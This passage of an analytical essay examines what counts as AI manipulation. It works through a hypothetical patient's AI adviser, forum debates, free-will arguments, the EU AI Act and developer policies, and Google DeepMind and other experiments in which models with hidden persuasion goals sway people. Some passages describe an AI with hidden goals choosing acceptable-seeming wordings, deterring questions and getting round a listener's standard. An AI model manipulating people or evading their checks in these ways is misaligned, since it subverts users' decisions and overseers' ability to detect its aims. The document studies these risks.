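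Control theory answers part of Byrnes's argument. The partisan adviser controls Mara's choice much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. If a leaflet frightens her, the adviser chooses a more reassuring wording, and if her sister reassures her, the adviser can stop. Better prediction makes this control more effective and lets an investigator describe it more precisely. But an adviser who keeps rephrasing an explanation until Mara understands it is also controlling her understanding, so we still have to decide which parts of her mind an adviser may control.

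### The parts of a single mind

The AI researcher John Wentworth offered an argument that a precise definition of manipulation exists, but the argument, which he calls "frustratingly non-constructive", does not supply the definition. He suggests that a general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones and handing each to another copy of the same problem-solver. A copy could often do better on its own problem by taking over the other copies and making them work on it too, but a mind whose parts did this could never finish anything complicated. Any very capable mind must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at the same one.

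Byrnes tested this with the example of a wet wool sweater. He wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry the sweater, but the only fast method is a hot dryer, which would shrink it. No part of his mind working on the drying solves the problem by deleting his wish to look nice, and he thinks this is because the brain has no such separate parts. He plans the drying with the evening in mind, just as someone looking closely at one corner of a painting still interprets it in light of the whole.

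Wentworth replied that the drying part would have no reason to delete the wish, but would harm the wish by accident by taking attention away from everything else. He said people often get caught up in a task this way and forget what it was for. Byrnes answered that people usually notice the failure afterwards and learn from it. The only lesson he saw for AI was that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from its mistakes, which he thinks many people already regard as the obvious plan.

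A third participant thought Wentworth's point held even if the brain has no separate parts. A woman who needs to buy food might tie a string round her finger as a reminder, but she would never consider making herself vomit to be hungrier later and buy more. Something makes her treat her future self as a partner rather than a device to exploit, and that still needs explaining.

Even if Wentworth is right, his argument may not apply to Mara. The parts of a mind serve the same larger goals, so when one part takes over another, the whole mind suffers. The partisan adviser loses nothing by changing what Mara wants. An AI could know exactly how to keep its own parts from manipulating each other and still have no reason to treat her the same way. Byrnes raises a related objection to Jacob Cannell's proposal for an AI that tries to increase people's power to achieve their goals. Byrnes took Cannell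 to mean that the AI would first learn what avoiding manipulation means in its own case. But an AI that wants paperclips resists changes to its goals only because they would lead to fewer paperclips. Unlike people, it isn't trying to find out what it wants. Cannell replied that this wasn't quite his view, and that an AI trying to empower people might sometimes find that manipulating them was the best way to do it. He thought any approach would face this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

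Another comment on Wentworth's argument is more useful for Mara's case. The commenter expects that a reasoner will repair a weakness if it discovers that certain strange strings of words can take over its goals. But the commenter expects it to keep its tendency to change its mind in response to evidence or good arguments, at least if it has some way to spot lies. We could then define manipulation as influence through weaknesses that the listener would repair if she knew about them. If Mara learned that a fact stated with the word "alive" makes her more confident than the same fact in other words, she would presumably want to be rid of that reaction, but she would not want to stop caring how many patients survive.

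### Consent and the listener's own standard

Some participants thought that the lack of a precise definition matters little in practice. One pointed out that there are clear cases, and that influence people have agreed to is guidance, therapy or coaching rather than manipulation. Another replied that, even leaving out cults, quite a few people agree to therapy and later feel that the therapist manipulated them. Someone who agrees to therapy predicts, based on what she knows of the therapist, that she will be glad of the changes, but she hasn't approved everything the therapist might do.

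Consent works better when it is specific. One commenter proposed that honesty is enough when an AI is only improving someone's predictions, but that the AI should ask before changing their preferences. He would probably agree to an AI making him enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want it to ask first.

Demski's own reply relies on a person's attitude to her future opinions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a "reflection principle", which in its simplest form says that

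credence now in a claim, given that your later credence will be x = x.

If you know that you will be 60 per cent sure of something tomorrow, you should be 60 per cent sure of it today. But you shouldn't defer to opinions you will hold when drunk, or after someone has systematically made you doubt your own memory. Demski calls a change of opinion "legitimate" if the person would defer to it in advance, and says that people who refuse heroin, although they know they would enjoy it and want more, are refusing an illegitimate change.

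Suppose Mara hears, before the conversation, that a full briefing would leave her with a credence of 0.60. She could reasonably adopt that credence at once. If she hears instead that A would leave her at 0.80 and B at 0.45, and that both report the same fact, she can't defer to both and has no reason to prefer either. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was probably a better word than "not manipulating" for what we want from an AI, but that it still wasn't a precise definition. Demski agrees that what makes a change legitimate is a large and complicated question.

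The simplest proposal was to tell an AI not to influence you in any way you would consider manipulation, and to report any doubtful cases. A critic imagined that the AI also has the goal of creating a world full of pink ponies. It could look for a conversation that leads you to choose the ponies without ever thinking that it is manipulating you. You would never object during the conversation, though you would object to the AI's search for it if you could see that search from outside.

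An AI can steer a listener using only wording she would not object to, because it needs just one wording that is both acceptable to her and effective. Suppose Mara's adviser can choose among 10,000 wordings and she would object to 99 per cent of them, which leaves 100. If each of these independently has a 5 per cent chance of leading her to the treatment the adviser wants, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent.

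The defender replied that an honest AI, if asked, would admit that it liked ponies and planned to emphasise how wonderful they are, and you could then tell it to stop. The critic said he would turn such an AI off, which would give it a reason to make sure he never asked. It could also arrange for someone else to ask, or commit itself in advance to a plan that sounded harmless when honestly described. According to the defender, all this assumes that the AI treats your standard as an obstacle. An AI that wanted to respect the standard would use all its intelligence to do so.

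Each of them is right about a different kind of AI. The listener's standard can guide an AI that wants to meet it, but it is a poor check on one that has other goals and can predict what the listener will accept. Byrnes also worries about relying on human judgement, because an AI with other goals might gradually change that judgement. He can imagine the AI noticing this pattern and disapproving of it, but he isn't confident that it would.

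### Diana and Ernie

Philosophers of free will have long discussed beings who can predict everything a person will do. The best-known recent case is Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from 2006. It concerns a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out that if she assembles a zygote in a particular way and places it in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring about the event. Ernie will be rational and self-controlled, and he will act after careful deliberation because he judges it best. The argument runs as follows:

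1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for what he does.
2. In these respects, Ernie doesn't differ significantly from anyone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

Compatibilists, who think that a fully determined choice can be free, have to reject one of the premises. Some reject the first and say that Ernie is free because he has every ability that freedom requires. Michael McKenna defended this kind of reply to a similar argument by Derk Pereboom. Others reject the second and say that Diana's plan makes Ernie different from the rest of us.

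To test whether Diana's intention matters, we can add another goddess, Flora, who makes an identical zygote because Mary wants a child. Flora foresees the same event but doesn't care about it. Her Ernie lives the same life as Diana's Ernie and has the same thoughts. If freedom depends only on how a person's mind works, the two Ernies are equally free or equally unfree. Pereboom similarly argued that his manipulated agents would be no more responsible if a machine that had formed by chance had affected them in the same way.

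Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that a manipulator does make a difference. Roughly, they look for whichever cause the action depends on most reliably as circumstances vary. If Mary had lived in a colder country or had less money, Diana would have designed a different zygote to get the same result. Ernie's action therefore depends more reliably on her plan than on his own deliberation. Ordinary causes such as genes and upbringing don't adjust in this way, and by the same reasoning neither does Flora, because the event plays no part in her plan.

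We can judge the goddesses without settling whether Ernie is responsible. Even if both Ernies are fully responsible, Diana used hers to get what she wanted and Flora didn't. Similarly, Mara can be responsible for choosing surgery and still have a complaint against the partisan adviser.

Mara also has a protection that Ernie lacks, because she had values and a way of weighing evidence before she met her adviser, so we can ask whether the adviser's words influenced her through them. Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to interfere with, because he didn't exist until she made him.

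### What a compatibilist can keep

Byrnes has written something close to compatibilism. In an earlier passage that a commenter quoted, he says that predicting a decision from physics means predicting that the person will think it over, consider her goals and then decide. Her deliberation is therefore part of what causes the decision. When the commenter called this a reinvention of compatibilism, Byrnes said he had never meant to present it as original.

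If causes can work through deliberation, they can also bypass it, and the difference doesn't depend on anything being uncaused. The adviser can predict the effects of the full briefing and the survival figure with equal certainty, but only the briefing would have led Mara to choose the drug if the evidence had favoured the drug. A complete model of Mara includes what she would have done in that case, so the adviser can distinguish the two kinds of influence better than an ordinary doctor can.

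One of Byrnes's readers proposed a similar test that varies the listener instead of the evidence. If an AI is manipulating people towards pink ponies, we can predict that they will end up choosing ponies without knowing anything about them, even if the AI has to study each of them closely. If it is counselling them, we need to know what they are like. Suppose the partisan adviser sees three patients with the same illness and picks a wording for each:

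| Patient | What matters most to the patient | Choice after the partisan adviser's wording | Choice after the full briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Living longer | Operation | Operation |
| Omar | Avoiding a long recovery | Operation | Drug |
| Ines | Being at home with her children this year | Operation | Drug |

The reader admitted that the test is rough. An AI might push people hard towards either pink ponies or magenta mermaids, depending on their first reactions. Good advice can also lead different people to the same answer, as when a doctor tells every smoker to stop. It therefore helps to vary the evidence as well, as Gorin's test does.

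Compatibilists have to give up the idea that an adviser who respects Mara's freedom leaves the outcome open. If the adviser knows that the briefing will lead her to choose surgery, then giving it determines her choice. They also can't say that a manipulated choice ultimately originates in someone else, since on their view no choice ultimately originates in anyone. When two equally good briefings would lead her to different treatments, both work through her deliberation, so the only way to tell whether the adviser was steering her is to know why the adviser chose one over the other.

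Byrnes is troubled by the question of why he should want an AI to avoid manipulation if the concept is confused. What remains of the concept is enough to answer it. Mara has good reason to want her treatment to depend on the evidence and on what she cares about, whatever she believes about free will.

An AI could understand this perfectly and still not care. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, Byrnes still looks for the right motives in human social and moral instincts, arguing that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. But he says his ideas for giving such an AI a goal work only for a few kinds of goal, such as those that are simple and concrete, that directly concern people's feelings, or whose achievement someone can calculate. An AI with a complete model of Mara could calculate what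 she would have chosen if the evidence had been different. The people training it would have no such model, so they couldn't easily check the answer.

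## Laws that prohibit manipulation by objective or effect

Regulators can't easily check an AI adviser's motives either. The European Union's AI Act (2024) partly avoids the problem, because Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulative AI systems whether distorting people's behaviour is their objective or only their effect. The ban took effect in February 2025. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

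1. Someone supplies the system in the EU, puts it into service there or uses it.
2. The system uses "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques.
3. The objective or the effect of these techniques is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
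5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The phrase "objective or effect" applies only to the third condition. The article therefore doesn't prohibit a system that a company designs to distort people's behaviour if significant harm is unlikely, or one that leads people to disastrous decisions without using any of the three kinds of technique.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the fullest official explanation of these conditions. It appeared two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Breaches carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual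 turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the ban narrowly.

### How the wording changed

The ban was originally much narrower, as these four versions show:

| Version | Techniques | Connection with distorted behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Subliminal | "In order to" distort it | Physical or psychological |
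| Council's draft, 2022 | Subliminal | Objective or effect | Physical or psychological |
| Parliament's draft, June 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect, by impairing an informed decision | Significant |
| Final Act, 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect, by impairing an informed decision | Significant |

The 2021 version would not have protected Mara, because a sentence she hears clearly is not subliminal. It might have done little for anyone else either. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, found no concrete evidence that AI systems had used subliminal techniques to manipulate people, and noted that psychologists still dispute whether such techniques work. Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, called the proposed ban unnecessary because other laws already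 protected people, and expected it to hold back legitimate uses of AI. Parliament nevertheless widened the ban.

In 2022, the drafters of the AI Act replaced "in order to" with "objective or effect", so that nobody would have to prove that a system used a technique with the purpose of distorting behaviour. A year later, Parliament added "purposefully" manipulative techniques to the list of prohibited techniques, which brought purpose back into the text. Zhong and colleagues objected that developers could escape the ban by claiming to have triggered people's mental shortcuts by accident. They proposed banning any system that "invokes" manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the final Act kept "purposefully".

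### What "purposefully" still requires

The two references to purpose are compatible if they apply to different things. Suppose a company deliberately makes a chatbot act clingy so that users will talk to it for longer, and some of them stop seeing their doctors as a result. The company chose the technique on purpose but didn't intend its effect on medical decisions. A ban on purposeful techniques with harmful effects could cover this company without proof that it wanted users to miss appointments.

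The European Commission does not require anyone to intend the harm or the distorted behaviour. It does not require anyone to intend the manipulation either, because it counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if the technique is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to do so. That objective can belong to the company that built the system, the organisation using it or the system itself.

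The Commission gives two examples of systems that manipulate people although no human meant them to. One learns manipulative techniques from training data that contain many instances of them. The other learns them because manipulative replies earn better ratings from people during training. Under Pepp and her co-authors' definition, the second system is clearly manipulative, because it uses the techniques partly as a result of their effect on people. The first is more like a hospital whose leaflets quote survival figures because each writer copied the last. The Commission counts both as purposeful, so its reading is broader than that definition.

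The Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", but only if the provider has taken appropriate precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. This is an odd test of purpose, because how carefully a provider tests a system afterwards doesn't affect whether the system became manipulative by accident. The precautions are relevant to whether the provider was negligent, and in practice the Commission seems to have turned "purposefully" into something close to a negligence rule. That answers most of the objection from Zhong and colleagues, but a court that took "purposefully" literally could reject this reading.

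The Commission also reads "purposefully" as applying only to manipulative techniques, not deceptive ones. A system is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. A system that makes up facts may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. A hospital's AI adviser therefore couldn't rely on this exception.

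Before the guidelines appeared, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) suggested in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that purposefully manipulative techniques be defined by incentives, intent and covertness, following Carroll and colleagues' (2023) definition. They also warned against relying too much on covertness, because tactics such as guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden. Recital 29, an explanatory passage in the final Act, deals with this by covering techniques that people notice but can't resist.

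### Applying the conditions to Mara's adviser

Suppose a hospital gives Mara an AI adviser, since the Act wouldn't apply to a human one. Suppose also that 80 of 100 patients are alive five years after starting the drug. That is worse than the 90 who survive the operation on the original evidence, but better than the 70 in the later study. The adviser foresees her choice in each of these cases:

| What the adviser does | Technique | Her decision | Likely harm | Banned? |
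|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the full briefing (D) | None | Informed | None | No |
| Says A to get her into surgery, which the evidence favours | Probably manipulative | Same choice as after the briefing | None | No |
| Says A to get her into surgery after the new study | Probably manipulative | Operation instead of the drug | 10 more deaths per 100 patients | Probably |
| Says B out of habit, when the evidence favours surgery | Arguable | Drug instead of the operation | 10 more deaths per 100 patients | Depends on the hospital's precautions |

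The adviser foresees the effect of every wording in all four cases, so foresight alone doesn't break the law. Legality depends on the technique, whether it impairs the listener's decision, and the harm.

Even a correct survival figure may count as a manipulative or deceptive technique. The European Commission says that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, and its examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. It also cites a ruling under consumer law that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. It describes lawful persuasion as giving people relevant and accurate information, explaining what the system is for and helping them to evaluate what they hear. The briefing fits that description much better than A does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that regulators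 who concentrate on accuracy will miss replies that contain no errors but influence people through framing, emphasis or tone.

Applying the fourth condition requires choosing a baseline, because the article doesn't specify what "otherwise" means. B changes Mara's decision if the baseline is the briefing, but not if it is silence. The Commission's account of an informed decision supports using the briefing, because under that account a person should understand the options, the risks and benefits of each and, where relevant, how the AI system may be affecting her behaviour.

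Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. This test would work badly for an adviser who chooses different words for each patient, because the words that persuade Mara might not persuade an average patient. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider the effect on a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised.

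Good predictions also make it harder for the hospital to deny responsibility for harm. The Commission considers whether the company that built or uses a system could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and it excludes harm from outside events that the company could neither foresee nor control. Its example is a user who becomes depressed because of something in his personal life that the provider didn't know about. If Mara's adviser records that her neighbour has died and forecasts how each wording will affect her, the hospital can hardly call her reaction unforeseeable. It might still argue this if the forecasts existed only inside a model that nobody could interpret.

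### Proving the cause

Suppose Mara hears B, takes the drug and dies within five years. Out of 100 patients like her, 20 die on the drug and 10 die after the operation. If the operation would save everyone whom the drug would save, then 10 of the 20 who die on the drug would have survived with the operation. So even if B certainly changed her choice, the chance that it caused her death is only 50 per cent.

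The words "reasonably likely" make this easier for the authorities. The Commission requires only a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm, and neither the behaviour nor the harm has to have happened yet. If B led 1,000 patients to take the drug instead of having the operation, about 100 more of them would die within five years, and an authority wouldn't need to know which ones. It could find out whether B has this effect by asking the hospital to assign wordings to patients at random, or by examining the adviser's forecasts.

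Evidence of effect is harder to get when each person has a long and unique conversation, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, discusses a Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot for six weeks. His widow blamed the chatbot, but he was already in severe distress, and Krook thinks it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone.

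Krook also argues that "intention" in the Act means reasonable foreseeability, citing a 2023 draft of its explanatory recitals. Applied to a speaker who foresees everything, this reading would be even broader than the rule in *Woollin*, under which a murderer intends what he knows is virtually certain. But in the Commission's guidelines, foreseeability matters mainly for deciding whether harm was likely and whether the provider should have prevented it, and it doesn't make a fair briefing a manipulative technique.

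### Manipulation without significant harm

The harm condition excludes many cases. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They suffer some discomfort and stress, but the health benefits outweigh these, so the ban does not cover the chatbot, even though it would still be manipulative on most method-based definitions.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* makes a useful distinction for such cases between "process harm" and "outcome harm". Manipulation always does process harm, because it tries to subvert the target's ability to decide for herself, but it does not always do outcome harm. The Act covers mainly outcome harm, and only when it is significant. The researchers wanted to detect process harm too, so they measured how often models used manipulative cues, whatever happened to the listener afterwards.

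To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting it is, and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises usually don't count, but serious injuries do. Recital 29 covers harm that builds up over time, which matters for chatbots that people use every day. But Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm from a long series of conversations that each seem trivial.

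Franklin and colleagues see another gap in the ban's focus on behaviour. An AI system might change what someone wants today but affect her behaviour only years later, when the two would be hard to connect. They propose extending the ban to systems that distort preferences. This would close the gap, but authorities would then need to decide which changes in preferences are distortions, without a harmful decision as evidence.

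A threshold is reasonable for a ban with such large fines, since without one a company could be fined over a flattering shopping assistant. But the threshold means the ban can't serve as a definition of manipulation. The partisan adviser who says A when the evidence favours surgery stays within the law because the hospital's interests happen to match Mara's.

### Separate rules for providers and users

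The European Union amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the manipulation ban, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

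These bans treat purpose and outcome differently for providers and for organisations that use their systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not supply a system that is intended to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks adequate safeguards. An organisation that uses the system breaks the law only if it does so for the purpose of generating the material.

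A manipulation ban written this way would avoid the confusion over "purposefully". The company that built Mara's adviser would have to prevent foreseeable manipulation, while the hospital would be responsible only if it used the adviser in order to manipulate patients. The drawback is that a hospital could knowingly keep using an adviser that steered patients towards worse treatments, as long as it used the adviser for some other reason.

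### Other laws that combine purpose and effect

Legislators have faced the same choice in competition, consumer protection, online platforms, privacy and share trading. The table shows what an authority must prove under some of the laws in these areas.

| Law | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU competition law, Article 101 | Not needed if it proves an anticompetitive effect | Not needed if it proves an anticompetitive object |
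| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Not needed | Likely to change an average consumer's decision |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Not needed | An online platform's interface deceives or manipulates users, or impairs their free and informed decisions |
| California Consumer Privacy Act, on "dark patterns" | Not needed, but relevant | An interface substantially impairs users' choice |
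| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | To induce others to buy or sell | Trading creates activity in a security or moves its price |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, on trades | Not needed | False or misleading signals or an artificial price, actual or likely |

The phrase "object or effect" has the longest history in competition law, where either is enough for a violation. If rival companies agree to fix prices, an authority doesn't have to show that prices rose. It judges the agreement's object from its terms, aims and context, and can consider the companies' intentions but doesn't have to prove them. If the agreement has no anticompetitive object, the authority has to compare the market with how it would have been without the agreement. Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, a bad objective isn't enough, because significant harm must also be at least reasonably likely. If the article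 worked like competition law, a hospital would break it by designing an adviser to push patients into surgery, even if surgery was best for all of them.

The AI Act's language about impairing an informed decision closely follows the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive doesn't require significant harm, and the European Commission explains that nobody has to prove a practice changed a consumer's decision. A private clinic that used one-sided survival figures to sell operations might therefore break consumer law without breaking the AI Act. The directive covers only businesses' dealings with consumers, so it doesn't protect voters from a political campaign.

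Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is narrower still. It covers the interfaces of online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, except for practices already covered by the consumer directive or EU data protection law. An explanatory recital in the Act defines dark patterns as practices that distort or impair users' choices "either on purpose or in effect". The Commission also counts dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act when they are likely to cause significant harm.

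In California, a company can't rely on a customer's consent to the use of her data if it obtained that consent through a dark pattern. Under regulations implementing the state's privacy law, an interface that unintentionally impairs choice may still be a dark pattern if the company knows of the effect and doesn't fix it. A company that could predict every customer's response would know of every such effect, so it would have to fix each one or risk losing the consent.

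American securities law is the only law in the table that requires both an objective and an effect. A pension fund that buys a million shares may know that its purchase will raise the price and lead other investors to buy, but it breaks section 9(a)(2) only if its purpose was to make those investors buy. A similar rule for advisers would cover the partisan adviser but not the hurried one, although both foresee that Mara will have surgery. It would be hard to prove which kind of adviser she had.

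The European rule on trades reduces that difficulty. An authority can prove manipulation from the misleading signals or artificial price, without showing why the trader acted. The trader can then defend himself by establishing that he had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Intent is still relevant to criminal penalties under a companion directive. A similar rule might suit an adviser who can foresee the effect of every wording. If the hospital chose a wording that foreseeably left Mara with a worse understanding than the briefing would have, the hospital would have to justify the choice, since it is much better placed than she is to explain how the adviser made it.

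## AI developers' rules and experiments on manipulation

The AI Act bans manipulation only when significant harm is at least reasonably likely, so what an AI adviser may say to Mara depends largely on its developer's rules. Developers have also begun to measure manipulation, so they have to decide what to count.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. In the January 2026 version, the rules on manipulation mostly concern method. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Under Anthropic's version of the disclosure test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how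 it is influencing them. Claude also may not try to create false impressions, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

An adviser who followed these rules would give Mara the full briefing. Saying A to get her into surgery relies on selective emphasis and, if the word "alive" itself reassures her, on a psychological weakness. The hurried adviser is a harder case because this adviser isn't trying to create a false impression, yet A has the same effect on Mara whoever says it.

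OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Its main rule on manipulation concerns aims. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. The partisan adviser breaks this rule, but the hurried adviser doesn't. What the rule requires is less clear if a hospital has told its AI adviser to favour surgery, because OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models override many of its guidelines, within limits, and the hospital's agenda isn't obviously the model's own.

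Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is about effects. It sets capability levels at which the company has to consider extra precautions. One level, added in September 2025, covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. This level gives Mara's adviser no instructions, because it concerns what a model can do to many people. A model that could get most of a country's patients to choose whichever treatment it promoted might reach the threshold even if it never used the ability.

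### Judging the words alone

The easiest way to check whether a model follows such rules is to read what it writes. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts and used language models to judge the replies of 16 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on average, but lower on some important rules, including one about avoiding political manipulation.

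A judge who saw only the text of A would find it accurate and relevant. The judge wouldn't know that the adviser had forecast a credence of 0.80, that B would have led Mara to take the drug, or why the adviser preferred A. Aim-based, effect-based and explanation-based definitions all depend on such facts. A method-based definition is easier to apply only when the method is visible in the words, as when a salesman invents a deadline.

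*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* criticizes benchmarks such as DarkBench, which tests for flattery and for tactics that keep people using a product. An attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes her mind, and a benchmark without human participants can't show whether anyone does.

Some benchmarks have a second model play the user. When the researchers tried this, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more than twice as often as it did with real people. They think this is probably because the simulated users behaved differently from real ones.

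### Google DeepMind's experiments

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They measured how often the model's replies contained manipulative cues ("propensity") separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour ("efficacy"). Propensity is a proxy for process harm, and efficacy is a proxy for outcome harm.

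They looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group of people
- casting doubt on the listener's surroundings, such as the news or the people around her
- casting doubt on the listener's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Neither A nor B contains any of these. B may frighten Mara, but the researchers count an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. The partisan adviser would therefore get a perfect score for propensity.

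Each participant first took a position on a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then turned over cards with arguments favouring one side. The others talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. One version of its instructions also called for manipulative cues. The other prohibited deception and fabrication, which put Gemini in much the same position as the partisan adviser.

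The table shows how many people switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured, among those who started on the opposite side.

| Subject | One-sided cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with a hidden goal, told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained a manipulative cue when Gemini had been told to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it hadn't. The share of people who switched differed between the two versions by about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The cues may have helped a little, but their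 frequency was a poor guide to how many people switched.

In the other two subjects, instructions to manipulate did lead more people to switch supplements, and to put still more money into the fund they already preferred. However, the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had tested their automated judge, so nobody knows how often cues appeared in the other two.

People were less likely to change their minds in Gemini's favor in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These correlations don't establish causation. Gemini may, for example, have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations could be due to chance.

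A propensity score depends heavily on who decides what counts as a cue. The automated judge correctly classified 95 per cent of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set chosen to include borderline replies. On a small sample of the harder replies, experts barely agreed with the judge and didn't agree with ordinary raters at all.

Efficacy doesn't measure manipulation either. Someone who asks Gemini how the two funds work may change her investments because she now understands them better. This is why the researchers call the measure "persuasive" efficacy.

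The baseline also matters, because the cards were one-sided too. The comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and may understate the model's total influence. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects. Either could explain why Gemini did no better than the health cards when it was not instructed to manipulate.

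After the conversation, participants could act on their views. People who had talked to Gemini were more likely to sign a petition on the policy and to stake a small bonus on their investments. In the health experiments, the manipulative version changed more people's preferences than the cards did, but it didn't lead significantly more people to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. An evaluator who measured only beliefs would have reached a different verdict from one who measured only purchases. Tarsney defines deception and manipulation separately, which would let an evaluator assess effects on beliefs separately from effects on choices.

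Participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health they strengthened their existing views less often, but were more willing to sign, donate or pay. These figures combine the people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards, so the differences may reflect how people in each country respond to such requests in general. The differences are still a reason not to assume that a model will have the same effects in one country as in another.

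### Harmful and helpful hidden incentives

In the Google DeepMind experiments, Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation with a real participant, so the results can't show what difference the goal made. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) varied the model's hidden goal in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They asked 1,035 people in Britain and the United States to choose an everyday question, on a topic such as money, health or relationships, and discuss it with GPT-4o. Some participants got a model with a harmful hidden incentive, such as making them emotionally dependent on it or getting them to spend more. Others got one with a "prosocial" hidden incentive, such as encouraging them to seek support from people they knew or pointing out cheaper options. A third group got one with no hidden incentive. In each group, the model had profiles of about half the participants, including their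 personality and values.

Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. When the model had a harmful incentive, their beliefs moved towards its goal by 10.4 points if it had their profile and 9.7 if it didn't. When it had a prosocial incentive, the changes were −0.4 points with the profile and −2.8 without it, neither significantly different from zero. The profile made no significant difference under either incentive.

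This doesn't mean bad advice is inherently more persuasive than good advice. Shen and colleagues point out that people may already have agreed with the prosocial goals, which would have left little room for them to shift further toward those goals. They also left these results out of the second version of their paper, so the findings need more support than the sample size suggests.

If the findings hold, the definitions classify the prosocial model differently. It had a hidden agenda and was allowed to use emotional tactics, which is enough for manipulation if any attempt at hidden influence counts. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, it wasn't manipulating anyone if it was trying to lead people toward sound beliefs. An effect-based definition would have hardly any effect to judge, at least on average.

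Shen and colleagues also applied nine measures from earlier research to the same conversations, using GPT-4o as the judge. Most were designed to detect things like deception, manipulative tactics or unethical persuasion. Only a rating of overall persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. The other eight were between −0.05 and 0.04.

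That isn't a defect in the detectors if manipulation is defined by method, and Shen and colleagues accept that identifying tactics is useful in itself. But a hospital that screened its adviser's words with these tools would learn almost nothing about how much the words influenced patients. Measuring only the influence would be no better, because a hospital that penalised large changes would prefer B to the full briefing.

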